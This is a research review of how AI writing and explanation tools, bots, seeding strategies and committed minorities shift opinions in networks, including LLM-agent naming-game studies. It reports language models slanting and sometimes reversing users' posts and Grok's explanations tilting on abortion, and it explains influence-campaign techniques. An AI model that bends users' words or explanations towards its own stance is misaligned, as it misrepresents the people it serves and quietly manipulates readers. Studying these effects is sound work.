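### Which way the models push

None of this matters much if an AI's edits push in random directions, since they would largely cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored the human and AI versions between 0 and 1.

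The models pushed in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for instance, shifted tweets towards the "in favour" side on abortion, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and towards the "against" side on atheism. Models from different developers mostly had similar biases, perhaps because they were trained on much the same internet text. This makes it harder for people to avoid the biases by switching tools, and the biases are less likely to cancel out when people use several.

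The main analysis left out posts whose stance the AI rewrite reversed, on the assumption that users would not publish them. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into posts that the classifiers scored as in favour, but reversed only 0.4% of those in favour. For the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and 0.9%. Some reversals look like misreadings. For example, one tweet made a sarcastic remark about melting ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, and a model rewrote it as a sincere warning with a hashtag for climate action.

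A model's stated opinions poorly predict the bias in its edits. Across models and topics, the correlation between the two was 0.41. The models wrote favourable statements about atheism but edited people's posts against it.

The classifiers are about 87% accurate on tweets, and they might mistake a more polished tone for a more favourable opinion. But when the researchers told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, the measured bias shifted in the expected direction, so the scores do seem to reflect opinion. A bigger limitation is that no users took part. People may reject the edits that distort their views most, which would weaken the push.

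Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature for readers, X's "Explain this post" button. They gave Grok the button's instructions, which X has published, and had it explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, with three claims per explanation. Another model classified the resulting 1,170 claims by stance.

Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. For pro-choice posts, 35% of its claims agreed with the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most agreed and 4% opposed. The researchers estimated the gap in support, which they call the support bias, at 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

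They then removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. Most of the bias came from a guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Including it raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it the bias was no longer statistically significant. One sentence, which says nothing about abortion, was enough to tilt the explanations that any reader of these posts would get. (Tsirtsis and colleagues think it unlikely that European Union law prevents biases of this kind.)

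The posts date from around 2016 and concern a single topic, so the audit is weak evidence about Grok's explanations in general. It does show that a platform can change the direction of the push with very little effort, and that different tools can push in different directions, since Gemma's edits moved posts on abortion the other way. If people write with one tool and read with the other, the two effects might partly cancel.

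### Simulated populations

Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated how such biases might spread through a real Twitter network of 81,306 users and about 1.8 million follower links. They gave each simulated user a random original opinion and a random level of stubbornness, and had a fixed share of users pass every post through an AI. They modeled the AI's changes on Gemma's actual edits, which are less regular than the formula's straight line.

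When 60% of users adopted the AI, the average opinion on abortion always shifted in the direction of Gemma's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side, which is also when a shift is most likely to change the majority.

Some simulated users kept changing their opinions for as long as the simulation ran, but the average opinion became stable on every network and topic the researchers checked. In this model at least, one can predict where the group will end up without being able to predict what a particular member will think.

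The figure of 8.9 warrants some caution. In the formula, a factor that large is possible only if stubbornness is about 0.1 or lower, however gentle the editing. The simulation does not meet the formula's conditions exactly, but its result also depends on people being very willing to abandon their original opinions. Nobody measured whether Twitter's users are that willing.

Grisold and Schneider simulated discussions without an averaging equation and compared groups of four very similar people with mixed groups of seven. An AI adviser told to be neutral changed the final ratings by 0.123 points on a five-point scale in the similar groups, but by 0.069 in the mixed ones. An adviser told to disagree, without any information about the user, had nearly the same effect in both, changing ratings by 0.128 points in the similar groups and 0.123 in the mixed ones.

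Grisold and Schneider suggest that similar people drive each other towards extreme views, which a neutral adviser then moderates, while members of a mixed group already hear other views from each other. This fits the idea of an invisible neighbour whose influence grows with its distance from everyone else's views. It also means that an AI with no slant can move a group's average view a long way if the group has drifted far from the middle.

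The comparison has weaknesses, however. The similar groups were smaller, so the groups differed in size as well as diversity. The measure also ignores direction, so random variation raises every figure. The simulated people may not have responded as real people would. Telling the disagreeing adviser about the user's background raised its effect in mixed groups from 0.123 to 0.211, whereas personal data has added little in most of the experiments with human participants.

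A simpler simulation gives some support to the general pattern. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), neutral language-model agents drifted further when they were more exposed to sources that never gave up a biased position, and further still when those sources were more biased. But the agents settled at a different speed from the simulated people in a classic opinion model, so even the two kinds of simulation differ in how opinions spread.

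### A voting message to 61 million people

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) provides evidence that a push travels between people. On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, the researchers randomly divided adults who logged in to Facebook into three groups. About 60 million saw a message that encouraged them to vote and displayed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 saw the same message without the faces, and about 613,000 saw no message. To check who had voted, the researchers matched 6.3 million users to public records.

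The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The message without them had no measurable effect.

The researchers estimated how far the effect spread by comparing the friends of people who had received the message with the friends of people who had not. Each close friend who received it made a user about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote, beyond any effect of the user's own message. Most users had several close friends, so these small effects added up. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends, making the total nearly six times the direct effect.

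*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reported a second experiment from the 2012 presidential election. The direct effect on turnout was 0.24 points, and the effect per close friend was 0.10 points. That meant about 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through friends, so the total effect was three times the direct effect.

The two experiments make it likely that people influenced their friends, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 2010 estimate of 0.22 points per friend is only a little above 0.17, the top of the range that chance alone would usually produce. The researchers also chose somewhat arbitrary cut-offs for a "close" friend, and the totals come from multiplying a small, uncertain effect by the number of such friends.

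The large indirect effect of a single message is notable because repeated averaging with balanced influence would not amplify it at all. This may be because voting does not spread like an opinion. In an averaging model, friends who have not received the push pull those who have back towards their old views. Someone who has decided to vote can take a friend along to the polling station, but a friend who stays at home may do little to stop them.

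The effect on actual voting spread detectably only between close friends, who made up 7% of friendships on Facebook. Bond and colleagues think some of this spread may have happened face to face. Other Facebook friends affected only whether people clicked the "I Voted" button. In 2012, news feed stories about friends who had voted had no detectable effect on the close friends of the people who saw them.

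This gives some reason to doubt that a slant in people's posts would spread as easily as it does in the Twitter simulation, where every follower link carries influence. An AI that edits posts can change what acquaintances appear to think, and therefore what people are willing to say in public. It does not edit what close friends say to each other in person, although it may already have influenced those friends.

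The experiment can also be used to check simulations in which language models play people. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) reran it with 19,785 artificial users. The message with friends' faces again did better than the one without, but the simulation greatly exaggerated the effects. The message with faces raised turnout by 5.6%, compared with 0.39 points among real users, and the message without faces, which had no effect on real users, raised it by 1.2%. If language models respond so much more strongly than real voters, the effects in Grisold and Schneider's discussions may be exaggerated too.

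### Whether people really average

Tsirtsis and colleagues chose the Friedkin-Johnsen model partly because it has more experimental support than most. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites a claim by Friedkin and a co-author that no other opinion model has gone through a sustained series of tests on people. In *Opinion Formation by Social Influence* (2015), Chacoma and Zanette called most such models "mere metaphors" because they had so little empirical basis.

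One of the better tests measured stubbornness instead of assuming it. Friedkin, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Mathematical Structures in Group Decision-Making on Resource Allocation Distributions*, put students in groups of three or four and gave them problems such as how to divide a state's budget. The students wrote down their answers privately, discussed the problem for up to half an hour, and then answered again. Each student then divided 100 chips among the group's members, including themselves, to show how much each person had determined that student's final answer. The number of chips a student kept measured their stubbornness.

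With these weights and the original answers, the model predicted how far each student's answer would move. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.77 and 0.85, depending on the problem, which is very good for a model with no adjustable parameters. But the students reported the weights after they had made up their minds. A student who noticed moving towards one member would naturally give that member more chips, so the test is partly circular. It is also easier to compromise on dividing a budget than on abortion.

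The groups behaved differently when a problem had a demonstrably correct answer. About a third of the students started with a wrong answer, but 27 of the 30 groups reached agreement, all on the right answer. Averaging the students' answers equally would have produced something in between. The equations can describe this result only by giving nearly all the weight to the students who were right, and nobody could know those weights beforehand without knowing who was right.

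When people see someone else's answer, they often keep their own instead of averaging the two. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues, 2013), 59 people answered factual questions, saw another participant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. They kept their answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time, and adopted the other person's answer 4% of the time.

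The model could still describe groups despite this, because if half the members ignore a message and the other half move some way towards it, the average moves much as if everybody had moved a little. The more serious problem is that people's responses depended on how far the other answer was from their own. When the two answers were close, people usually kept their own and became more confident in it. They moved most when the difference was moderate, and paid less attention to very distant answers. In a linear model, a more distant opinion always has a larger effect, so the model probably overstates how much people move towards those they strongly disagree with.

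The same experiment allows a rough guess at how much weight people give to others' answers. On average, those who compromised stayed closer to their own answer than to the other person's. Even if they had all gone exactly halfway, people would have moved only about a quarter of the distance on average (0.43 × 0.5 + 0.04). If the other three-quarters were all due to stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen sense, an AI with m = 0.9 would shift average opinion by only about a third of its one-off bias.

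But an experiment with only one revision cannot show whether participants were anchored to their first answer or would have moved another quarter of the way each time they met someone new. The network damps an AI's push if people stay anchored, but it can amplify the push several times over if they keep moving.

Opinions measured after persuasion stops are more informative, and they suggest that the anchor is fairly strong. The effects of Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations and of the slanted chatbot in Velez and colleagues' pilot both faded within months. People seem to return towards their earlier opinions, as stubborn people do in the model, although forgetting or hearing opposing arguments could produce the same pattern. Measuring the network effect would require slanting the messages in some real communities, leaving others alone, and following both for months. Tsirtsis and colleagues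 call for a large study of this kind on an online platform.

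## Who has to be reached for influence to spread

A platform that edits everyone's posts does not have to choose an audience, but an influencer without a platform usually reaches a few people first and relies on them to pass the message on. Researchers call the choice of these first people seeding. Whom these people know may matter a great deal, even if their individual beliefs hardly matter. Influencing a group would then still take detailed knowledge, but of relationships instead of personalities.

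### The best starting points

In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos set out the standard version of influence maximisation, the problem of choosing which people to give a message so that it reaches the most others on average. The influencer knows the whole network and can give the message to a fixed number of people, say ten. In the simplest model, everyone who receives the message gets one chance to pass it to each of their contacts, and each attempt succeeds with a known probability.

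Choosing the ten people with the most contacts can be wasteful, because popular people often know each other and reach the same audience. A computer can't try every combination either, because a network of only 1,000 people contains about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of ten. Kempe and colleagues proved that finding the best group is NP-hard, which means no known method is sure to do it quickly in a large network.

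They also showed that a simple "greedy" method does fairly well. It first picks the person who would reach the most people alone, then repeatedly adds the person who would increase the total most. This works because a new seed adds less the more seeds there already are. Suppose the best possible ten seeds would reach 1,000 people. At least one of them must reach at least 100 alone, so the first greedy choice also reaches at least 100, leaving a gap of at most 900. Adding all ten of the best seeds would close that gap, so one of them must close at least a tenth of it, and the next greedy choice does at least as well. After ten choices, the gap is at most 1,000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 349 people, so the greedy seeds reach at least 651. With more seeds, the guaranteed share of the best possible reach falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

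All this assumes an accurate map of the network. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (2024) explains how a few missing links can ruin a forecast of where a message will go. One unrecorded friendship with someone in a distant part of the network lets the message reach people who weren't expected to hear it, and it spreads especially fast there because nobody has heard it yet. This may not matter to an influencer who cares only about how many people hear the message, since the seeds may still be well chosen even if the forecast of who hears it is wrong.

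### Doubts about influential people

In practice, campaigns tend to use a rougher rule and look for "opinion leaders" with many contacts. The idea dates from the 1950s, when the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that the mass media influence most people indirectly, through a minority who follow the news and talk about it.

In most of the simulations Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds ran for *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007), highly connected people did little to produce large cascades of influence. Large cascades depended on whether enough ordinary people were easy to influence. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size isn't explained by the spark that started it. If they are right, someone trying to influence a population needs to know how receptive it is more than who its best-connected members are.

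Field evidence is mixed on whether recruiting well-connected people helps a behaviour to spread. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, list trials in which it helped and others in which it did no better than recruiting people at random, or did worse. One reason may be that central people are often slow to take up anything new. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* (2018) describes a microfinance programme in India that always started with village leaders, and more people joined in villages where the leaders were more central. But this was not an experiment, so the villages may have differed in other ways.

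### A few more people chosen at random

An influencer may not have to find well-connected people, even where they matter. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, studied the same kind of spread as Kempe and colleagues. They found that either a slightly larger set of randomly chosen seeds reaches more people than the best possible set, or even the best possible set reaches few people.

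Akbarpour and colleagues' 2018 draft illustrates this with a star-shaped network, in which one central person knows everybody and the others know only that person. Each attempt to pass on a message succeeds half the time. If the influencer starts with the central person, half the network hears the message. One person chosen at random will almost certainly be at the edge and will reach the central person only half the time, so on average a quarter of the network hears it. With five people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them tells the central person is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 97%, so the message reaches almost as many people as if it had started with the central person. People with many contacts are easy to reach by chance because many others can tell them.

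The draft also reports tests of the idea on real networks. In a model of the Indian microfinance programme, eleven random seeds did nearly as well as ten central ones. Among Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds nearly matched five central ones within two rounds of conversation. The draft cites an estimate that mapping the networks of 120 Indian villages would take more than eight months and cost about $190,000, or almost $1,600 a village. That money would pay for a good deal of extra outreach.

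The result holds only if one contact is enough to pass the message on, people talk often, and the influencer can wait. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the proofs describe averages over randomly generated networks and cover only messages that reach a substantial part of the population. Akbarpour and colleagues point out that the result can also fail when the aim is to stop a message. "Vaccinating" a few random people against a rumour leaves the central ones free to pass it on, so defenders may need a map of the network even when the people spreading the rumour do not.

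### When one contact is not enough

Sociologists distinguish simple contagion, in which one contact is enough to pass something on, from complex contagion, in which people adopt a belief or behaviour only after reinforcement from several contacts. A single friend can tell you that a shop has closed, but you might want to hear from several before you change how you farm.

Which seeds work depends on how many trained neighbours a person needs to learn from. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues illustrate this in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021) with a network of eight farmers, two of whom are trained as seeds. If farmers can learn from one trained neighbour, 70% of the possible pairs of seeds inform everyone within two rounds. If they need two, 40% of the pairs inform nobody else, and even the best pairs reach only three of the other six farmers.

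Two random seeds usually can't start a complex contagion because they have too few contacts in common. In a village of 200 households with ten contacts each, two random households share fewer than one contact on average (200 × 45 / 19,900 = 0.45). If the influencer seeds 20 random households instead, about a quarter of households will have at least two seeds among their contacts. Random seeding can therefore work even for complex contagion, but it takes a tenth of the village.

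Simulations show the same disadvantage. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (Jackson and Storms, 2017) simulated cases where people adopted a behaviour only after several neighbours had. Random seeds achieved about half of the best possible spread, while a greedy method based on the network's structure achieved about 80%. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) compared random seeds with seeds who were neighbours. Neighbours did better in clustered networks, where people's friends tend to know each other, if a single contact was rarely enough. In networks with random links, random seeds did slightly better because they were in touch with more people.

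### Farmers in Malawi

Beaman and colleagues tested this in 200 villages in Malawi. Government advisers trained two farmers in each village in pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Hardly anyone there used it, although it raised the trained farmers' yields by about 44%. The researchers asked more than 80% of households in each village whom they consulted about farming, and randomly assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing the two farmers.

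In one group, they chose the pair that would spread the method furthest if farmers needed to learn from about two people (complex contagion). These were usually two central farmers with contacts in common. In another, they chose the best pair if learning from one person was enough (simple contagion), typically one central farmer and one in a remote part of the network. In a third, they used the complex-contagion rule but guessed who knew whom from where people lived. In the last group, the government's advisers chose as they normally would.

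| How the two farmers were chosen | Villages where anyone else adopted by year 3 | Other farmers who had adopted in year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| For complex contagion | 85% | 11.1% |
| For simple contagion | 73% | 8.1% |
| By location | 73% | 8.8% |
| By government advisers | 54% | 7.5% |

All three of the researchers' methods were significantly better than the advisers' at getting the practice to spread at all. But the differences among the three could be due to chance, as could the differences in adoption rates in the last column. In the second year, the adoption rate had been significantly higher in the complex-contagion villages than in the advisers' villages, by 3.6 percentage points.

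Comparing individual farmers gives the best evidence that they needed more than one source. After a year, farmers connected to both trained farmers were 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting than those connected to neither. For farmers connected to just one, the difference was 0.2 points. In the second year, two connections raised adoption by 3.9 points and one by 1.2, though the gap could be due to chance. A lack of conversation probably doesn't explain the failures. Each year, about 18% of farmers said they had talked about pit planting with a trained farmer, which the researchers estimated was enough for simple contagion to take off from randomly chosen seed farmers.

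The trial does not directly test the claim about random seeds, because the advisers' choices were not random and every village had exactly two seeds. It leaves open whether ten random farmers would have done as well as two carefully chosen ones.

It also suggests that how many households know both chosen farmers may matter more than how popular the farmers are. In the complex-contagion villages, 18% of households knew both, compared with 6% in the simple-contagion villages. The farmers chosen by location were not very central, but 10% of households knew both, and the practice started to spread in as many villages as it did when the researchers used the full map to choose farmers for simple contagion. Training two neighbours may be a reasonable substitute for a survey.

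### Friends of random villagers in Honduras

An influencer can also find useful seeds with little effort by picking people at random, asking each to name a friend, and starting with those friends. People with more friends have more chances to be named, so the friends will on average be better connected than the people who named them.

In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments in isolated villages* (2024), Edoardo Airoldi and Nicholas Christakis mapped the social networks of 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras. Some households received 22 months of education about the health of mothers and young children. The share of households that received it ranged from none to all, depending on the village. The researchers chose households either at random or by asking random villagers to name friends, and measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices.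 Choosing the named friends reduced the number of households needed to reach a given level of uptake across the village. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and the effects reached friends of friends of the people who received the education.

The researchers needed their map to measure the spread, but someone can use the method without one and without knowing anything about the friends except their names.

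Hsiao and Christakis used an earlier trial, with 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages, to ask why starting with the most popular people sometimes fails. They argue that this approach works less well in networks where a few people have most of the ties, especially when a behaviour needs a lot of reinforcement. In such networks, the popular people's contacts have few ties to each other. Each contact hears from the popular person but from hardly anyone else, so the behaviour stalls after one step. This would explain how popular people can be individually influential and still be a poor choice for starting the spread.

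### Automated accounts

Unlike trained farmers, bots (automated accounts) never change their minds, and one operator can run many of them. Research on where bots have the greatest effect mostly uses simulations, and it gives further reasons to doubt that targeting popular people is best.

*Information Pollution by Social Bots*, by Lou, Flammini and Menczer, simulates users with limited attention who share posts of varying quality while bots add bad ones. Bots that targeted random users lowered the overall quality of information more than bots that targeted hubs, the users with the most connections. Reaching a critical fraction of the network also mattered more than producing eye-catching posts. The two findings are probably related, because bots that all target the few hubs reach overlapping audiences, while random targets are scattered across the network.

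A bot can also have less influence overall if it is too persuasive. *The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) simulated 144 people, each linked to twelve neighbours and holding beliefs on three subjects. When one person tells another a belief they do not share, the listener adopts it with a probability equal to the proportion of subjects on which the two already agree. Keijzer and Mäs added a bot with fixed beliefs, one of which nobody else held at the start, and measured how many people eventually adopted that belief.

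When the bot was linked to more people, it converted more of them directly, but fewer people adopted its belief overall. When the bot was not very active, linking it to 95% of the population instead of 5% reduced the share of people who adopted its belief from about 84% to 77%. More active bots also did worse. When the bot was linked to nearly everyone, raising its activity reduced the share of direct contacts who ended up with its belief from 84% to 55%.

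This happens because an active bot changes its contacts so fast that they soon have nothing in common with their other friends, who then stop listening to them. A less active bot leaves its contacts similar enough to their friends to pass the belief on. Spreading it this way takes longer, and the results vary more between runs. The finding held in several kinds of network, but it relies on the rule that people with nothing in common cannot influence each other. The experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues found that real people pay less attention to very distant views, but they probably don't ignore them completely.

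Targeting helps in some models. In *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks*, Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 people who held opinions between 0 and 1 and listened only to others with fairly similar opinions. Among them they placed a few stubborn agents whose opinion was always 1. When there were very few agents, placing them in the most central positions brought the final average opinion to about 0.65, compared with 0.55 for random positions. With more agents, the advantage fell to about 0.05.

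The advantage of central positions largely disappeared when the agents started at 0.5 and moved towards 1 in stages. Random placement then worked about as well, and with 2% stubborn agents it was among the best methods. Agents in central positions gathered a large group around 0.5 so quickly that it lost contact with everyone else, much as the active bot's contacts did. A single agent that shifted gradually could bring at least 85% of the population close to 1. Nobody should expect this of real people, because the simulated people put no weight on their original opinions and so had nothing pulling them back.

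### Letting the recommender find the audience

Social media recommender systems rank posts using what users have engaged with before, so an influencer may not need to find an audience themselves. *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022) tested this with 100 simulated people whose opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, clustered around 0.5. A simple recommender predicted whether each person would engage with a post from how far the post's opinion was from their own. The researchers ran otherwise identical simulations with and without one bot whose opinion was always 0.8.

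The bot shifted everyone's opinion 11 to 15 points from where it would otherwise have been, mostly in the bot's direction. The recommender also gave less weight to the distance between opinions, because the bot's behaviour led it to overestimate how willing people were to engage with distant views. It applied this estimate to all users, including those who had never seen the bot.

The title overstates how indirect the influence was. About two people engaged with the bot's posts in each round, which adds up to roughly 180 engagements, or nearly two per person, over the 90 rounds after the recommender took over. People also passed the bot's influence on to each other. The recommender ran both with and without the bot, so the comparison measures the bot's effect but not how much of it came through the recommender. Pescetelli and colleagues acknowledge that real recommenders are far more complex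 and that they tested only one small network in which everyone could see everyone else's posts.

### What knowledge of each person adds

None of these ways of choosing seeds uses a person's personality or beliefs. Such information is useful in mathematical models that treat persuasion as a control problem. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews models in which a controller pushes on each person's opinion separately and adjusts the push as that opinion changes. It proves that such a controller can bring any population to agree on any opinion. This result is limited because the proof allows the controller to push on each person as hard as everyone else combined, but it does show that knowledge of individuals can help bring people with different views to the same chosen opinion.

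Treating people individually also works better in models with less powerful controllers. In one, the controller can influence only a set of leaders, and adjusting the push to each leader is more effective than giving them all the same one.

In another model, two rival campaigns compete for voters who copy their neighbours' opinions. One campaign's strategy is fixed, and the other has a limited budget to respond. When both are weak compared with ordinary social influence, the responding campaign does best by targeting roughly the same people as its rival, however many contacts they have. It therefore needs to know what its rival is doing more than who is popular. Choosing targets this way helps most when the rival has concentrated on a few people, and less when the rival has spread its effort evenly.

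A controller can also change who hears whom, as a platform can by altering its feed. This is much harder to do precisely. A population of 1,000 people has nearly a million possible links to adjust. The controller must also keep the population from splitting into groups that no longer listen to each other. If everyone's opinion moves past the target, the controller cannot bring them back.

### Which knowledge an influencer can do without

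Influencing a group requires little knowledge of its individual members. Tailoring messages to individuals usually adds little, and none of the seeding methods that worked in the village trials required knowing what anyone believed.

Knowledge of the network's structure is harder to do without, though an influencer can manage if one contact is enough for someone to adopt the behaviour and there is room to add a few more seeds and wait longer. If there are only a few seeds and the behaviour needs reinforcement, choosing the wrong people can mean that nothing spreads, as happened in almost half of the villages where Malawi's advisers chose the seeds. Even then, a rough guide such as who lives near whom or whom people name as a friend may be enough.

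AI probably makes knowing a network's structure less valuable, because it makes it easier to contact more people at the start. An operator who can contact a tenth of a population does not have to work out which two people to start with. But the farmers in Malawi learned from neighbours they already consulted, and a new automated account has no such relationships. Keijzer and Mäs note that real bots tend to be well connected to each other but to few humans. Adding accounts that nobody listens to would not provide the reinforcement that complex contagion needs.

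## How a committed minority changes a shared convention

An influencer's accounts may be more effective inside a group whose members have to deal with one another. In the standard models, a committed minority is a set of members who never change their position. It has little effect until it reaches a certain share of the group, called the critical mass, and then nearly everyone else switches. Most of the evidence is about conventions, such as what to call something, where people care more about agreeing with each other than about which option they agree on.

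### The naming game

Researchers usually study this with the naming game. Suppose that everyone in a group calls the woman in a photograph Emma, and a few committed members start calling her Mary. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analysed a simple version in which each turn has three steps:

1. Chance picks a speaker and a listener.
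2. The speaker says a name they know, choosing at random if they know both.
3. If the listener already knows that name, both of them forget the other one. If not, the listener adds it to the names they know.

Committed members take part like everyone else, but they only ever say "Mary" and never learn "Emma".

An Emma user who hears "Mary" once now knows both names. They then keep whichever name they hear next and drop the other. When 5% of what people hear is "Mary", they hear it twice in a row about once in 400 tries, and at 10% they do so once in 100. Doubling the number of people who say "Mary" therefore roughly quadruples the rate of conversion, and every convert starts saying "Mary" too. The majority can win converts back as fast as the minority makes them only while the minority is below the critical mass.

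In a very large population, the critical mass in this model is 9.79%. When 5% of the population is committed, Xie and colleagues' equations settle with 89% of people still knowing only "Emma", between 5% and 6% knowing both names, and fewer than 1% having switched. Just below the critical mass, about 65% know only "Emma", 16% know both and 10% have switched. With slightly more committed members, the only stable outcome is that everyone says "Mary".

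A finite population always switches eventually, if only by chance. But when the committed minority is below the critical mass, the expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population will in practice never switch. Above the critical mass, the wait grows only logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in population adds the same amount of time.

The sharp threshold comes from the rule by which people change their minds. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) contrasts this rule with the Moran process, in which individuals simply copy one another and even an uncommitted minority always has some chance of taking over. Xie and colleagues say their model suits opinions that people lose little by changing.

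### Groups of people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a face. Both partners typed a name for it without seeing the other's answer. Each gained $0.10 if the names matched and lost $0.10 if they didn't, though their total could not fall below zero. Afterwards, participants saw only their partner's answer, and they did not know how large the group was.

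Each group soon settled on a name. Confederates working for the researchers then all entered a different one for the rest of the game. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the final round. In the groups with 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others adopted it, and in a group with 31%, everyone did. The confederates succeeded in changing the name in one group but failed in another that had only one fewer confederate.

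The 25% figure is approximate, because the largest minority that failed was 21%, the smallest that succeeded was 25%, and no sizes in between were tested. Each group also had only one minority size, so the result for any given size comes from one or two groups.

The threshold was higher than in Xie and colleagues' model probably because people remember more than the last name they heard. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which people use whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 interactions. The model correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices. If 15% of the names someone hears are "Mary", the chance that most of their last 12 are "Mary" is about 1 in 1,500. At 25%, it is about 1 in 70. The critical mass in this model is 24.2%.

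Longer memories make a lucky run for the minority less likely. With a memory of four interactions, a minority must make up a little over 10% of the group to change the convention, and with a memory of 100 it must make up 40%. A minority might therefore more easily change a convention that people have only just begun to use.

### Populations made only of AI agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play the naming game with one another. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt listed the agent's last few interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a shared name, usually within about 15 rounds.

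The critical mass varied widely. A population of 48 Llama 3 agents dropped one name when a single agent, about 2% of the population, was committed to another. A population of Llama 2 agents kept its preferred name until 67% were committed to the alternative. With Llama 3.1, agreement on the weaker of two names collapsed without any committed agents.

Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose each of two letters about equally often, and showed a preference only after a few interactions. Testing one agent in isolation would therefore not have revealed which name was weaker, so an influencer would need to test the agents together.

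Even within one population, the critical mass depends on both the existing convention and the one replacing it. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a 3% minority could move DeepSeek agents from one word to another, but moving them back took more than 63%. Some conventions that resisted direct replacement could be replaced in two steps, through a third option, but fewer than a tenth of these two-step routes needed less total commitment than the direct one.

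The critical mass also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents whose choices followed patterns taken from four language models. In the network with the most unequal numbers of connections, the median critical mass was 16% when committed agents were placed at random, 3% when they had the best-connected positions, and 35% when they had the least-connected ones. Knowing the network helped much more here than Akbarpour and colleagues found it did for messages that need only one contact to spread.

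A committed minority does not always have to stay. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent a list of everyone else's opinions and asked which of two positions it supported. The agents remembered nothing from one turn to the next. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, this formula described their choices well:

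P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

P is the probability that an agent picks the first position. The group's current opinion, m, runs from −1 when everyone supports the second position to 1 when everyone supports the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h is their own preference for the first position, and tanh is a function that converts any number to a value between −1 and 1.

Suppose that β is 2 and the agents slightly prefer the first position, with h = 0.1. In an evenly divided group, each agent picks the first position 60% of the time, and the group drifts towards it. But if 90% already support the second position, each agent picks the first only 6% of the time, so the group stays where it is. If the preference were stronger, at h = 0.4, agents in the same group would pick the first position 17% of the time. That is more than the 10% who hold it, so the group would gradually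 return to the first position.

De Marzo and colleagues found that stubborn agents can shift a group's opinion, but the shift doesn't always last. They added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones that supported gender self-identification over biological sex classification. The stubborn agents, 41% of the enlarged group, pulled the others to the opposite position, and the others stayed there after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, which the model strongly preferred to the alternative, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary shift. The researchers say that stubborn agents making up less than 10% of a group can be enough for some pairs of opinions, but their main example of a lasting change took far more.

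### People and AI agents in the same group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put people and AI agents into the same game. Each session had 24 players. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired them at random, and each partner wrote a sentence describing the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were. People earned more for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

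The agents were copies of the model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, instructed to score as many points as possible, which the people were also trying to do. Nobody told the agents to promote a particular description, so they were not a committed minority.

| AI agents | People | Agents' share | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0% | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 12.5% | about 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 33.3% | 0.534 |
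| 12 | 12 | 50% | about 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 75% | 0.725 |

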